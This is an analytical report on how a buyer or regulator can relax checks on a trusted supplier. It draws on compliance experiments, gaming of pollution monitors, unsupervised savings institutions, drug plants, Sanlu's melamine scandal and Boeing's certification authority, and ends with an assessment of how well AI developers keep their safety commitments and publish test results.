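The buyer would do better if it could commit to inspecting at a steady rate, even when it feels sure of the answer. This is a good argument for a switching rule fixed in advance. Some of the checks that keep a trusted supplier honest will look pointless at the time, and a buyer that decides case by case will skip them.

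### Sorting suppliers by past compliance

Many firms obey regulations even though inspections are rare and the fines are often smaller than the cost of complying. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation based on firms' records. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) described and tested his scheme in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

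The regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects the good group rarely and fines violations lightly, and it inspects the bad group often and fines heavily. A firm in the good group moves to the bad group if an inspection finds a violation. It has some chance of returning if it then passes an inspection. That chance gives firms in the bad group a reason to comply even when the expected fine alone would not. Economists call this effect leverage.

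In Cason and Gangadharan's version, the regulator inspects the good group 20% of the time, with a fine of 50, and the bad group 50% of the time, with a fine of 300. Suppose a firm in the bad group would have to pay 200 to comply this period. Its expected fine for violating is 150. But if it complies, it has a 50% chance of being inspected and, if inspected, a 90% chance of returning to the good group. Returning would save it about 277 in the future, so the chance of returning is worth about 112 after discounting. This reduces the net cost of complying to about 88, which is less than the expected fine, so the firm complies.

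The same firm violates the rules as soon as it is back in the good group, where the expected fine is only 10. Firms with very low compliance costs always comply, and firms with very high costs never do. Those in between comply only when the regulator is watching closely. This is awkward for a buyer who wants to reward a clean record with lighter checks, because the reward is the opportunity to cheat.

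Cason and Gangadharan tested these predictions on 114 students at Purdue University, who earned between $6.75 and $15.25. Each student decided 61 times whether to comply or violate, over seven sequences with different costs and chances of returning to the good group. Each sequence had a 90% chance of continuing after each decision, so nobody knew which decision would be the last.

| Cost of complying | Chance of return after a passed inspection | Violations in the good group | Violations in the bad group |
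|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 17% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 73% | 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 83% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 86% | 49% |
| 200 | 90% | 89% | 37% |
| 375 | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 375 | 90% | 93% | 64% |

Students in the good group cheated most of the time, as the theory predicts, except when compliance was almost free. In the bad group they complied much more often, and more still when they had a good chance of returning to the good group. But they did not switch sharply between complying and cheating. When compliance cost 200 and the chance of return was 10%, a profit-maximising firm in the bad group would always violate, but students did so only about half the time. Cason and Gangadharan explain this as imperfect calculation, with people making fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. They found no sign that fear of risk was responsible.

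When returning to the good group was easy, students in the bad group behaved better, but more of them returned to the good group and cheated there. Across all decisions at a cost of 100, students violated 59% of the time with the easy return and 47% with the hard one. At a cost of 200, the figures were 70% and 58%. The exact percentages mean little because the sequences were short and students started in a random group. But the results suggest that a buyer should be slow to restore light inspection, even though this means more inspections.

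Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, had already compared Harrington's scheme with purely random audits and with Friesen's scheme, in which the regulator never inspects the good group but moves firms out of it at random. They found a trade-off between more compliance and fewer inspections. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Clark and colleagues used neutral labels for the choices, while Cason and Gangadharan used "comply" and "violate", but the results were close in the most similar conditions. Compliance was 12% in the good group and 75% in the bad group, compared with Cason and Gangadharan's 11% and 63%.

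Real firms may well cheat less than students playing for a few dollars, who have no licence to lose and no patients to hurt. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also questions the theory, objecting that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their costs. *Regulatory dealing* explains the puzzle differently, suggesting that the US Environmental Protection Agency tolerates some violations to get firms to comply elsewhere.

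Another proposal adds a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. In theory this greatly reduces violations. But Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspections sometimes mistakenly find violations at compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator is back to inspecting everyone.

A buyer can reduce the temptation to cheat in the good group by checking past shipments. In an earlier tax experiment that Cason and Gangadharan describe, people caught cheating had either their next returns or their past ones audited. People complied less when only future returns were at risk, because they could cheat until an audit caught them and then behave for two periods. Behaving afterwards could not protect them from audits of past returns. Cason and Gangadharan doubt that regulators can do this for pollution, since nobody can go back and measure last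 year's emissions. The syrup company can do it for glycerin by storing samples from skipped lots. One failed test would then expose all the seller's recent shipments to testing, not just the next one.

### What the supplier stands to lose

The models differ in many details, but a self-interested supplier stays honest in them for much the same reason. One deception must bring in less than it puts at risk:

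*extra profit < chance of detection × share of future profit lost × future profit*

In the game with 50 rounds, suppose that each round instead has a 2% chance of being the last. After any round, an honest supplier can then expect 49 more, worth 1 each. If the buyer checks a quarter of shipments with a test that has a detection power of 0.9, and leaves for good when it finds cheating, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.9 × 1 × 49, or about 11. A supplier that could make an extra 1 by cheating stays honest by a wide margin. That margin disappears if any one of the terms is small enough:

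| Situation | Chance of detection | Share of future profit lost | Future profit | Expected loss from cheating | Does an extra profit of 1 tempt the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | 22.5% | 100% | 49 | 11 | No |
| Supplier expects only three more shipments | 22.5% | 100% | 3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Test catches 5% of cheating | 1.25% | 100% | 49 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Buyer takes away only 5% of its business | 22.5% | 5% | 49 | 0.6 | Yes |

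A supplier's future business can shrink without any change in its record. A seller that is about to close a factory or run out of cash has less reason to protect its reputation than it had a year earlier. If the supplier knew the game would last exactly 50 rounds, its most profitable plan would be to stay honest for 47 and cheat in the last three. Perret and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that neither player knows when the game will end. A buyer can't make that assumption, and should check more when it learns that a supplier is in trouble.

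The extra profit from cheating can also jump. The supplier in the table would resist any deception worth less than 11 shipments' profit, so it could keep a spotless record for years if no larger opportunity arose. That record is weak evidence of what it would do if the price of pure glycerin suddenly multiplied. Buyers should therefore consider how much the supplier could have gained by cheating while it earned its record, as well as how long the record is.

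Checks deter cheating only if a supplier that is caught loses something it values. Under the usual switching rules, a supplier returns to fuller inspection after a lot is refused. If the buyer pays for the extra tests, a dishonest supplier may see this mainly as the end of a profitable period and wait for the next one. The threat is stronger if a trusted supplier gets larger orders or faster payment and loses them when it fails a check. It is weakest when the buyer has no other supplier. The sole supplier of an essential ingredient can expect to keep most of its business after a scandal, so even a test that catches every bad lot may do little to keep it honest.

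## What happened where checking was relaxed

Relaxed checking is hard to study because a buyer who checks less also learns less about what happens afterwards. Researchers therefore need another source of information about the supplier's work. They have used a satellite that passed over pollution monitors, the accounts of savings institutions whose supervisors had resigned, and the FDA's inspection data on drug plants. Checking in those studies was lighter mostly because of budgets or accident, so they show how lighter checking affects suppliers in general. In China and at Boeing, regulators relaxed checks because of past results. Those cases are harder to interpret but closer to the decision a buyer faces.

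### Air quality on unwatched days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from more than 1,200 sites to decide whether counties meet the legal limits on particulate pollution. Most particle monitors draw air through a filter that someone has to collect and send to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that running a site cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and about $21,000 if it ran every sixth day. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of monitors ran every sixth day. The EPA publishes each year's monitoring calendar in advance, so anyone can look up the days on which these monitors will run.

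If a county breaks the air pollution limits, its factories face stricter permits, more inspections and larger fines, and the federal government can withhold highway money. The county and its factories therefore have a reason to want clean air on the monitored days in particular.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, also measured pollution on the unmonitored days. He used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates the particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. His main sample covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties over 13 years. In each six-day cycle, pollution was flat for the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored one.

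| Sites and circumstances | How much dirtier the air was on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored every sixth day, all periods | 1.6% |
| Monitored every sixth day, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
| Monitored every sixth day, after a month far below the limit | No detectable gap |
| Monitored every third day | Under 0.3%, which could be chance |
| Monitored every day, compared on the same six-day calendar | No detectable gap |
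| Mostly monitored every sixth day, for pollutants with no legal limit | No detectable gap |

Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so few other explanations fit. Zou also looked at 490 sites where a sixth-day monitor had closed. The gap at those sites had been about 2.1%, and it disappeared after the monitor closed, even though the official calendar still marked the same days.

A gap of 1.6% is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, and on its own it would rarely change a decision. The 7% gap could. If the five unmonitored days are 7% dirtier, the true average is 5.8% higher than the monitor's. A county whose monitor averages 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre would then really be at 15.3, which is over the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. (This assumes that particles at ground level vary in the same proportion as the satellite's measure,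 which covers the whole column of air.)

After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it used to run and hardly changed on the others. So local polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without postponing the pollution to the days between. The main harm was a misleading record, because the EPA treated readings from the county's cleanest days as typical.

It isn't clear who cut back. Zou doubts that factories could have coordinated it alone, because they don't usually see last month's readings, while local governments do. Zou did find that governments timed some public warnings for the monitor. Many governments issue these warnings on bad days, asking people to drive less and save energy. Among 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, or roughly 100 warnings timed this way. Gaps were also larger where local industry could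 adjust its output easily. The presence of wood-product plants, which run at about 60% of capacity, strongly predicted a large gap. Coal power plants, by contrast, often run around the clock, and slowing down for a day would be expensive.

The gap was correlated with pollution in the previous month, but not detectably with pollution two months earlier. A good record therefore did predict honest behaviour, because a county well inside the limit had nothing to hide, but only for a matter of weeks. A regulator who had relaxed monitoring because of five good years would have been most exposed to dishonesty in the first bad month that followed.

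Local agencies that run their own monitors can also create a gap in the data by switching one off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down when the local government had forecast bad air. They started with one monitor in Jersey City, then tested more than 1,300 across the country. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Most of the country had no such cluster, but in those 14 areas a regulator would be wrong to assume that missing readings are unrelated to pollution.

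### Lighter monitoring that did no measurable harm

The sites that ran every third day are the best evidence that checking less can be harmless. They took a third as many readings as a daily site, and Zou found no reliable difference between their monitored and unmonitored days. The sample was large enough to rule out a gap of about 0.8%, half the size of the one at sixth-day sites. There was also no less to hide at the third-day sites, since about 33% of them broke some limit in a given year, compared with 30% of the sixth-day sites.

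If costs rise evenly with the number of samples, a site that samples every third day costs about $25,000 a year, which is $16,000 less than a daily site and $4,000 more than a sixth-day one. Moving all of the roughly 600 sixth-day sites to the third-day schedule would add around $2.4 million a year at the EPA's 1993 prices, so most of the gaming might have been cheap to prevent.

Zou did, however, find a significant response when he looked only at third-day sites far from any daily monitor, and he found no gaming at sixth-day monitors that shared a site with a daily one. Some third-day sites may therefore have shown no gaming because there was a daily monitor nearby. If so, a regulator that put every site on the lighter schedule would remove the daily monitoring that had prevented gaming.

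Another limitation is that Zou compared days within the same cycle, so a place where the air got equally worse on all days would show no gap. His result rules out substantial gaming of the calendar at third-day sites, but not a general decline in effort that daily monitoring would have prevented.

### Savings institutions without supervisors

A savings and loan association, or thrift, takes deposits and traditionally lends the money to people buying houses. In the early 1980s, twelve regional bodies supervised US thrifts alongside federal examiners, who went through a thrift's books looking for technical violations. The supervisors had more discretion. They visited thrifts, judged the quality of the loans and the managers, and pressed boards of directors to correct problems.

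Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied a region that lost nearly all of its supervisors at once. In September 1983, the office that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport connections. The move was rushed and the relocation packages were small, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Almost all of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two field agents were left to supervise almost 500 thrifts across the five states, whereas a few years later a full load was three thrifts per supervisor.

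The number of examinations fell by 28%, and many of the rest lasted part of a day instead of several days. Normal supervision did not return for about two years.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the region with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. They asked how much more the region's thrifts changed between the end of 1981 and the middle of 1985.

| Measure | Change compared with thrifts elsewhere |
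|---|---|
| Share of assets in risky property investments | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | 15% to 21% more growth |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Capital without accounting devices | Down about 1 percentage point |

Capital absorbs a thrift's losses. The unsupervised thrifts reported slightly more of it than before, so anyone who relied on their filings would have thought them safer. The increase came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which the rules allowed thrifts to count as capital but which could not cover losses on a bad loan. Thrifts at the time reported capital averaging only about 3.5% of assets, so losing a full percentage point of capital that could absorb losses mattered.

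Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised thrifts' odds of failure by 30%, causing about 24 additional failures that cost the public insurance fund $5.4 billion. The region's insolvent thrifts also stayed open longer. Its failed thrifts were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below required capital a year before they failed.

At the beginning of 1986 the other regions agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks of examinations. For many thrifts it was the first full examination in two or three years. Supervisors made more than 500 criminal referrals, and risky investment stopped rising relative to the rest of the country. The visiting staff knew nothing about the thrifts beforehand, which suggests that even an uninformed check has some effect on people who are used to not being checked.

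Only one region lost its supervisors, so the argument depends on ruling out other causes there. The most obvious is the falling price of oil, on which the economies of Texas and Louisiana relied. But Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri both produced little oil, and thrifts in Arkansas took on more risk than those in Missouri, which was in another region. Texas thrifts behaved no worse than others in their region. Commercial banks in the same places had a different supervisor and showed no increase in risk. Kandrac and Schlusche reached the same main conclusions in the version they published in 2021.

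The size of the effect may not carry over to other industries. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just opened these risky investments to thrifts, so supervision disappeared just when thrifts were most tempted to make them. Government insurance also shifted much of the loss to others. And Kandrac and Schlusche call their method of estimating additional failures naive, because it combines average effects on each kind of risk with the usual link between those risks and failure.

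Thrifts that had plenty of capital when the supervisors left increased their risky investments as much as thrifts that had little. Capital isn't a record of honest claims, but a regulator would naturally have used a figure like it to decide which thrifts to leave alone, and it would not have predicted which ones would take on more risk.

### Drug plants between inspections

Quality can also decline without deliberate cheating. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used FDA inspection data from drug plants around the world to track how well each plant followed the routines that protect product quality. It found that adherence commonly declined over time and that an FDA inspection halted the decline. Plants differed considerably in how much their adherence declined.

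Mergers also appeared to make adherence worse, while acquisitions appeared to halt its decline, much as an inspection does. A change of ownership is therefore too vague a warning sign for a buyer. A plant whose new owner sends in its own inspectors may be adhering better than before, while one still combining two sets of procedures probably needs a visit.

In Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Anand attributes the decline to complacency. He thinks the common belief that people get better at a task by repeating it leads managers to expect a stability that isn't there. In announcing the study, the University of Illinois News Bureau noted that the decline occurs even though drug makers are strictly regulated and their products have to be consistent. Siemsen recommended that the FDA treat a plant as more likely to need an inspection the longer it has gone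 without one, and that it inspect after every merger. He advised companies to stage renewals of their own, such as mock inspections attended by senior managers.

Inspection data can't fully establish that the decline was innocent. Inspectors see a plant only when they visit and must infer what happened in between. A plant whose manager quietly cut the cleaning budget would look much the same to them as one whose crew gradually stopped following the cleaning procedure. Richard Manning, an economic consultant who commented on the study for the Medical Industry Leadership Institute, added that it could not show how plants can avoid these lapses, and that its data did not allow comparisons beyond the US and Europe, although drug manufacturing was growing fast in Asia.

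Inspections can lose their effect even when they take place on schedule. Today's Medical Developments describes a study by George Ball, Siemsen and others that followed individual FDA investigators. The risk that a plant would later have to recall a product was 21% higher when an investigator inspected it for the second time and 57% higher by the third, regardless of how the investigator rated the plant. Siemsen suggests that managers relax once they know the investigator. The investigator may also have stopped noticing things, in which case the same number of inspections would detect fewer problems. Changing the inspector costs much less than adding inspections. However, the study is observational, and the FDA may have had reasons for sending the same people back.

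Bad inspection results were associated with fewer drug shortages afterwards in a study by Anand, Ball and two other researchers, according to Gies College of Business (2025). If that is right, finding problems early was better for supply than leaving them alone, which weakens the argument for reducing inspections because they disrupt supply. Manning had noted earlier that US drug shortages rose from 154 in 2007 to 456 in 2012, and that the quality problems behind many of them often coincided with FDA inspections. The later study tested this connection more rigorously.

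### Sanlu's exemption

In 2000 China began exempting some products from routine quality inspections, to spare good companies repeated examinations. China Daily's *Inspection exemptions for food producers cancelled* (2008) describes the conditions. A company needed a long record of quality, a large market share, and standards at or above the national or international level. Its product then had to pass three state or provincial inspections in a row. Once exempt, the company continued to report on quality, and the national inspection agency made spot checks once a year.

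Sanlu, a large dairy company in Shijiazhuang, held one of these exemptions. In September 2008 it emerged that its infant formula contained melamine, a toxic, nitrogen-rich industrial chemical. Laboratories estimated the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen, so melamine made milk appear to contain more protein than it did.

By the morning of 17 September, an early official count had reached three dead infants and 6,244 sick ones, of whom 158 had acute kidney failure. The first of the three had died on 1 May. The government ordered tests of every dairy product from every producer that day, 17 September. The agency withdrew Sanlu's exemption and, also on 17 September, ended exemptions for all food producers.

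Three passes are a very short record. At the usual 95% confidence level, three clean checks in a row can't rule out a product that is faulty 63% of the time. A longer run would not have helped either, because nobody had tested dairy products for melamine.

For the same reason, the exemption probably didn't cause the poisoning. If inspectors had tested every batch of Sanlu's formula by the standards of the time, they would have missed the melamine, which might have made the results look better. Inspectors eventually found melamine in 69 batches from 22 companies. But the exemption did put a label on the package that parents could read as a general assurance of safety, when the finding behind it was only that the product had met certain standards on three occasions.

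The raw milk was adulterated before it reached the factory. Fonterra, the New Zealand company that owned 43% of Sanlu, recalled a batch of its own brand that Sanlu had made under licence, and blamed local raw milk that it believed was contaminated. A dairy can follow every procedure in its own factory and still produce contaminated powder if the milk it receives is contaminated. The exemption depended on the record of the company named on the tin, and the published conditions did not require a new review when that company's suppliers changed what they delivered.

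China responded by rewriting its dairy standards to allow tests for melamine and other substances that don't belong in food. The change was necessary, but it only guards against adulterants that somebody has thought of. A protein test that doesn't count nitrogen-rich chemicals as protein would remove the reason for adding them.

### Boeing's certificates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can authorise a manufacturer's employees to certify aircraft on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees belong to a separate unit that is supposed to act independently of the company's commercial goals. One of the unit's jobs has been to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a particular newly built aircraft is safe to fly.

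The FAA took this job back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. In September 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production quality, the FAA (2025) gave part of it back. From 29 September, the unit and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks for some aircraft of both types. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the unit's weeks and its own for eight months. Full authority returned to Boeing three days later.

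The FAA restored trust more carefully than China did. It returned the authority in steps, compared Boeing's results with its own, and said it would keep inspecting the factories. It is harder to tell what the comparison proved, because the FAA gave no figures in its announcement and didn't explain who recorded the findings or how close the "comparable" results were.

Suppose the FAA and Boeing's unit each recorded an average of four faults per aircraft in their own weeks. They might have been equally strict with equally good aircraft. But aircraft in the FAA's weeks might instead have had five faults each, of which inspectors found 80%, while aircraft in Boeing's weeks had ten, of which the unit found 40%. In that case, one fault per aircraft would remain after an FAA week and six after a Boeing week.

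Boeing also knew which weeks were the FAA's and which were its own, just as American counties know when their monitors will run. An airliner takes longer than a week to build, so the factory could hardly have worked to two standards, but it might have held a doubtful aircraft back for a few days until its own week. If FAA inspectors made the findings in both kinds of week and looked equally hard, comparable results are fair evidence that Boeing did not do this. The FAA could settle the question by reinspecting a random sample of the aircraft Boeing's unit has approved, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

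Even a perfect comparison would cover only a trial period, when Boeing knew it could regain its authority and when even an opportunistic supplier would behave well.

Eight months is long enough to compare everyday defects, such as a badly fitted panel, but much too short to compare how often each side would miss a fault that could bring an aircraft down. If Boeing's unit approved 150 aircraft (an invented number) during the trial and none had such a fault, the true rate could still be as high as one in 50.

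The last check before delivery is also a poor place to catch some faults, whoever carries it out. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. According to the FAA's own dates, it had been issuing the certificates for the 737 MAX since 2019, so the regulator itself did the final sign-off on this aircraft. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) nevertheless presents Boeing's loss of certificate authority as a result of the accident.

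The FAA's argument for handing the task back is therefore better than it may sound. It says its inspectors will spend the time on earlier stages, watching critical assembly work and looking for trends. An inspector who watches a panel being installed is more likely to notice missing bolts than one who sees only the finished aircraft. On this view, the FAA moved its checks to a stage where they are more effective. It may also have reduced them, but the announcement doesn't give the number of inspectors or hours that will go to the factory floor, so it's impossible to tell.

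An airworthiness certificate also cannot reveal a bad design. The FAA approves designs separately, by issuing a type certificate, and if the approved design is dangerous, every aircraft built exactly to it will pass. The 737 MAX is an example. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the largest version, which the FAA approved in October 2026, has an improved system for measuring the angle at which the wings meet the air, which addresses safety concerns from the crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing must include the new protections in every newly certificated 737 from October 2027, and owners must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The 737 MAXs that Boeing's unit and the FAA carefully compared belong to the fleet that now needs these changes. When the FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed the safety-critical parts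 of that design work.

Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reported in September that Boeing had paid a $3.1 million fine for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA had found hundreds of breaches of quality procedures at Boeing's 737 factory and at its fuselage supplier. Boeing had also sought certificates for two aircraft that were not fit to receive them. After a member of Boeing's certification unit concluded that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed that member to approve it so that it could be delivered on schedule.

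These events came before the trial, so they don't contradict its results, but they show that the unit's independence was under pressure quite recently, when the FAA was issuing the MAX certificates and the unit had less power than it has now. The fine was the largest the law allowed, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Boeing could easily absorb it as a cost of doing business. Other measures probably hurt Boeing more. The FAA capped 737 production at 38 a month until October 2025, and Boeing lost authority over its own certificates for years. The July announcement doesn't name any result that would lead the FAA to take that authority away again. By early October Boeing had held the authority for eleven weeks, too short a time to tell whether standards have slipped.

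### Four routes of drift

Drift took different routes in these cases, and the check that reveals one kind may miss another.

| Route | Example | When quality is worst | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited gap | Counties with sixth-day monitors, thrifts without supervisors | While nobody is checking | Unannounced checks, or an independent measurement |
| Decaying routine | Drug plants | Long after the last inspection | Regular inspections, and an extra one after a merger |
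| Changed input | Raw milk with melamine | From the moment the input changes | Tests of incoming material, and a duty to report new sources |
| Hazard the checks never covered | Melamine in dairy tests, aircraft design in final certification | At any time | A new kind of test, or reports of injuries |

An exploited gap is the most deceptive of these, because the supplier's record stays clean or even improves. The thrifts' reported capital rose while their real capital fell. When a routine decays, the next ordinary inspection has a fair chance of finding the problem, since nobody has prepared for the inspection. Better timing of inspections helps in both cases. It helps little with a changed input, which may surprise the supplier as much as the buyer, and not at all with a hazard that the test can't detect.

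A single failure can have more than one cause. Melamine was a changed input that went unnoticed because the tests didn't cover it. Somebody had also exploited a weakness in what the protein test measured, rather than in when it was done. The missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines jet could have come from a careless routine, pressure to deliver on time, or both.

A buyer that keeps samples can often work out what went wrong with a supplier. Suppose the cough-syrup company discovers an impurity in glycerin from a seller it has trusted for years, and tests the samples it kept from every lot. If the impurity appears only in lots that the seller could expect to go untested, the seller was probably cheating. If the level rises gradually over many months, the seller has probably let a routine slip. A sudden jump suggests a new source or process. If the impurity is there all along, even in lots that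 passed every test, the company has been running the wrong tests.

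## What the records of AI developers show so far

Nobody keeps a record of an AI developer's past claims and whether each proved true, so anyone judging its track record has to piece one together. Researchers have compared developers' promises with their public documents, and outside testers have examined some of the developers' test results. Outsiders learn about a developer's internal procedures mostly from the developer itself.

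### Promises to governments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the files needed to copy a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where the documents showed it had kept its promise.

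OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 4, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, since no company scored above 66.7%.)

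Wang and colleagues used only what the companies published about themselves, so a point means that a company described doing something, and OpenAI's score doesn't mean that it kept 25 promises. In this report's terms, most of these points are certificates that nobody has tested. A missing point may only mean that the company didn't publish what it does, and there can be good reasons for a company not to explain how it guards its model weights. Some points were also very easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although only eight of the 16 make models that produce them.

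The companies' promises were hard to check. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, and they disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, about a quarter, before the team settled them in discussion. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the vague wording of the commitments. A company can't build much of a track record by keeping its promises if careful readers disagree this often about whether it kept them.

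The promise that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 was easier to check, because it included publishing a safety framework, a policy for evaluating and managing severe risks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers, seven of which made the promise. In July 2026 it found that five of the seven had published a framework, while Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai had not.

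A developer's published safety framework may commit it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field, but many commitments were also too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

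It is even harder to find out whether the companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

### When a developer withdraws a promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI. Keeping that promise could have been very expensive. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

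There is a decent case that Anthropic did not break its promise. As far as is publicly known, it had never reached a new level without the protections it thought necessary, so the condition for a pause had not arisen. The policy had said from the start that Anthropic would update it regularly. Anthropic also announced the change and explained its reasons, which is more like a glycerin seller telling its customers that it will no longer test for diethylene glycol than like one falsifying a certificate.

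But those customers would have to start testing for it themselves, and anyone who relied on Anthropic's pledge is in a similar position. The pledge was useful because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew it because competition had created that disadvantage, as a sceptic would have predicted in 2023. It is therefore fairest to record the pledge as withdrawn, rather than as kept or broken. The withdrawal isn't evidence that Anthropic's test reports are inaccurate, but it is a reason to treat the company's other promises that could put it at a disadvantage as statements of what it currently intends.

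The pledge lasted 29 months. The policy has changed more often since then, with four more versions in its changelog between February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. Anthropic's public list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller revisions but none for version 3.0, perhaps because the rewrite was so extensive. A promise can add to a track record only if it stays in force long enough for someone to test it, so an outsider who wants to know whether Anthropic follows its policy should first check which commitments have stayed in every version.

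The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. All four had also banned military uses of their models and reversed those bans by 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. As the institute describes them, however, these statements would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries all stopped together, and they include no trigger for starting a pause or criteria for ending one. A developer can't build a track record by keeping a promise that has no trigger, because it could hardly break such a promise.

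The institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is stronger evidence of its commitment than a promise it could have kept without losing business. But when an interviewer later asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about its possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use was within Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. A developer that doesn't know how a customer uses its model has trouble confirming that the customer is staying within its limits.

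### Test results

No one can find a developer's test results false without having results to check. The Future of Life Institute looked at what nine developers had published by early June 2026 about testing their flagship models. The nine were the five developers with published frameworks, plus Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

| What the developer reported for its flagship model | Developers, out of nine |
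|---|---|
| Tests of help with biological or chemical weapons | 5 |
| Tests of help with cyberattacks | 5 |
| Tests of ability to automate AI research | 4 |
| Tests for deception or scheming | 5 |
| Tests for manipulating people | 3 |
| A new controlled trial of how much the model helps people do harm | 0 |
| An independent review of the developer's own evaluations | 0 |

In the five areas in the top rows, developers reported tests in 22 of 45 possible cases, which left no result to confirm or refute in the other 23. A developer that publishes no test results has no false ones on its record, so counting known errors makes the most secretive companies look more reliable than the evidence supports.

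The bottom row matters most for this report. The institute looked for any mention that outside experts had verified the accuracy of the developer's dangerous-capability tests and judged its interpretation of them, and found none for any of the nine models. Outsiders had run their own tests on some of the models, which is useful but doesn't show whether the developer ran its own tests properly.

Even a sound test result may not apply to the product on sale, because the developer may change the model after testing it. The institute notes that Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests, though the company described the changes in its documentation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they had tested.

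#### A recommendation withdrawn

A developer can be wrong about how well a test measures its models, as OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench shows. In this popular programming test, a model is given problems from real software projects and must write a change that passes a set of hidden checks. OpenAI published an improved version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and used it to track progress under its own safety framework. It abandoned that version in February 2026 because models had increasingly seen the problems in training, and recommended a harder one called SWE-bench Pro (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It retracted that recommendation in July.

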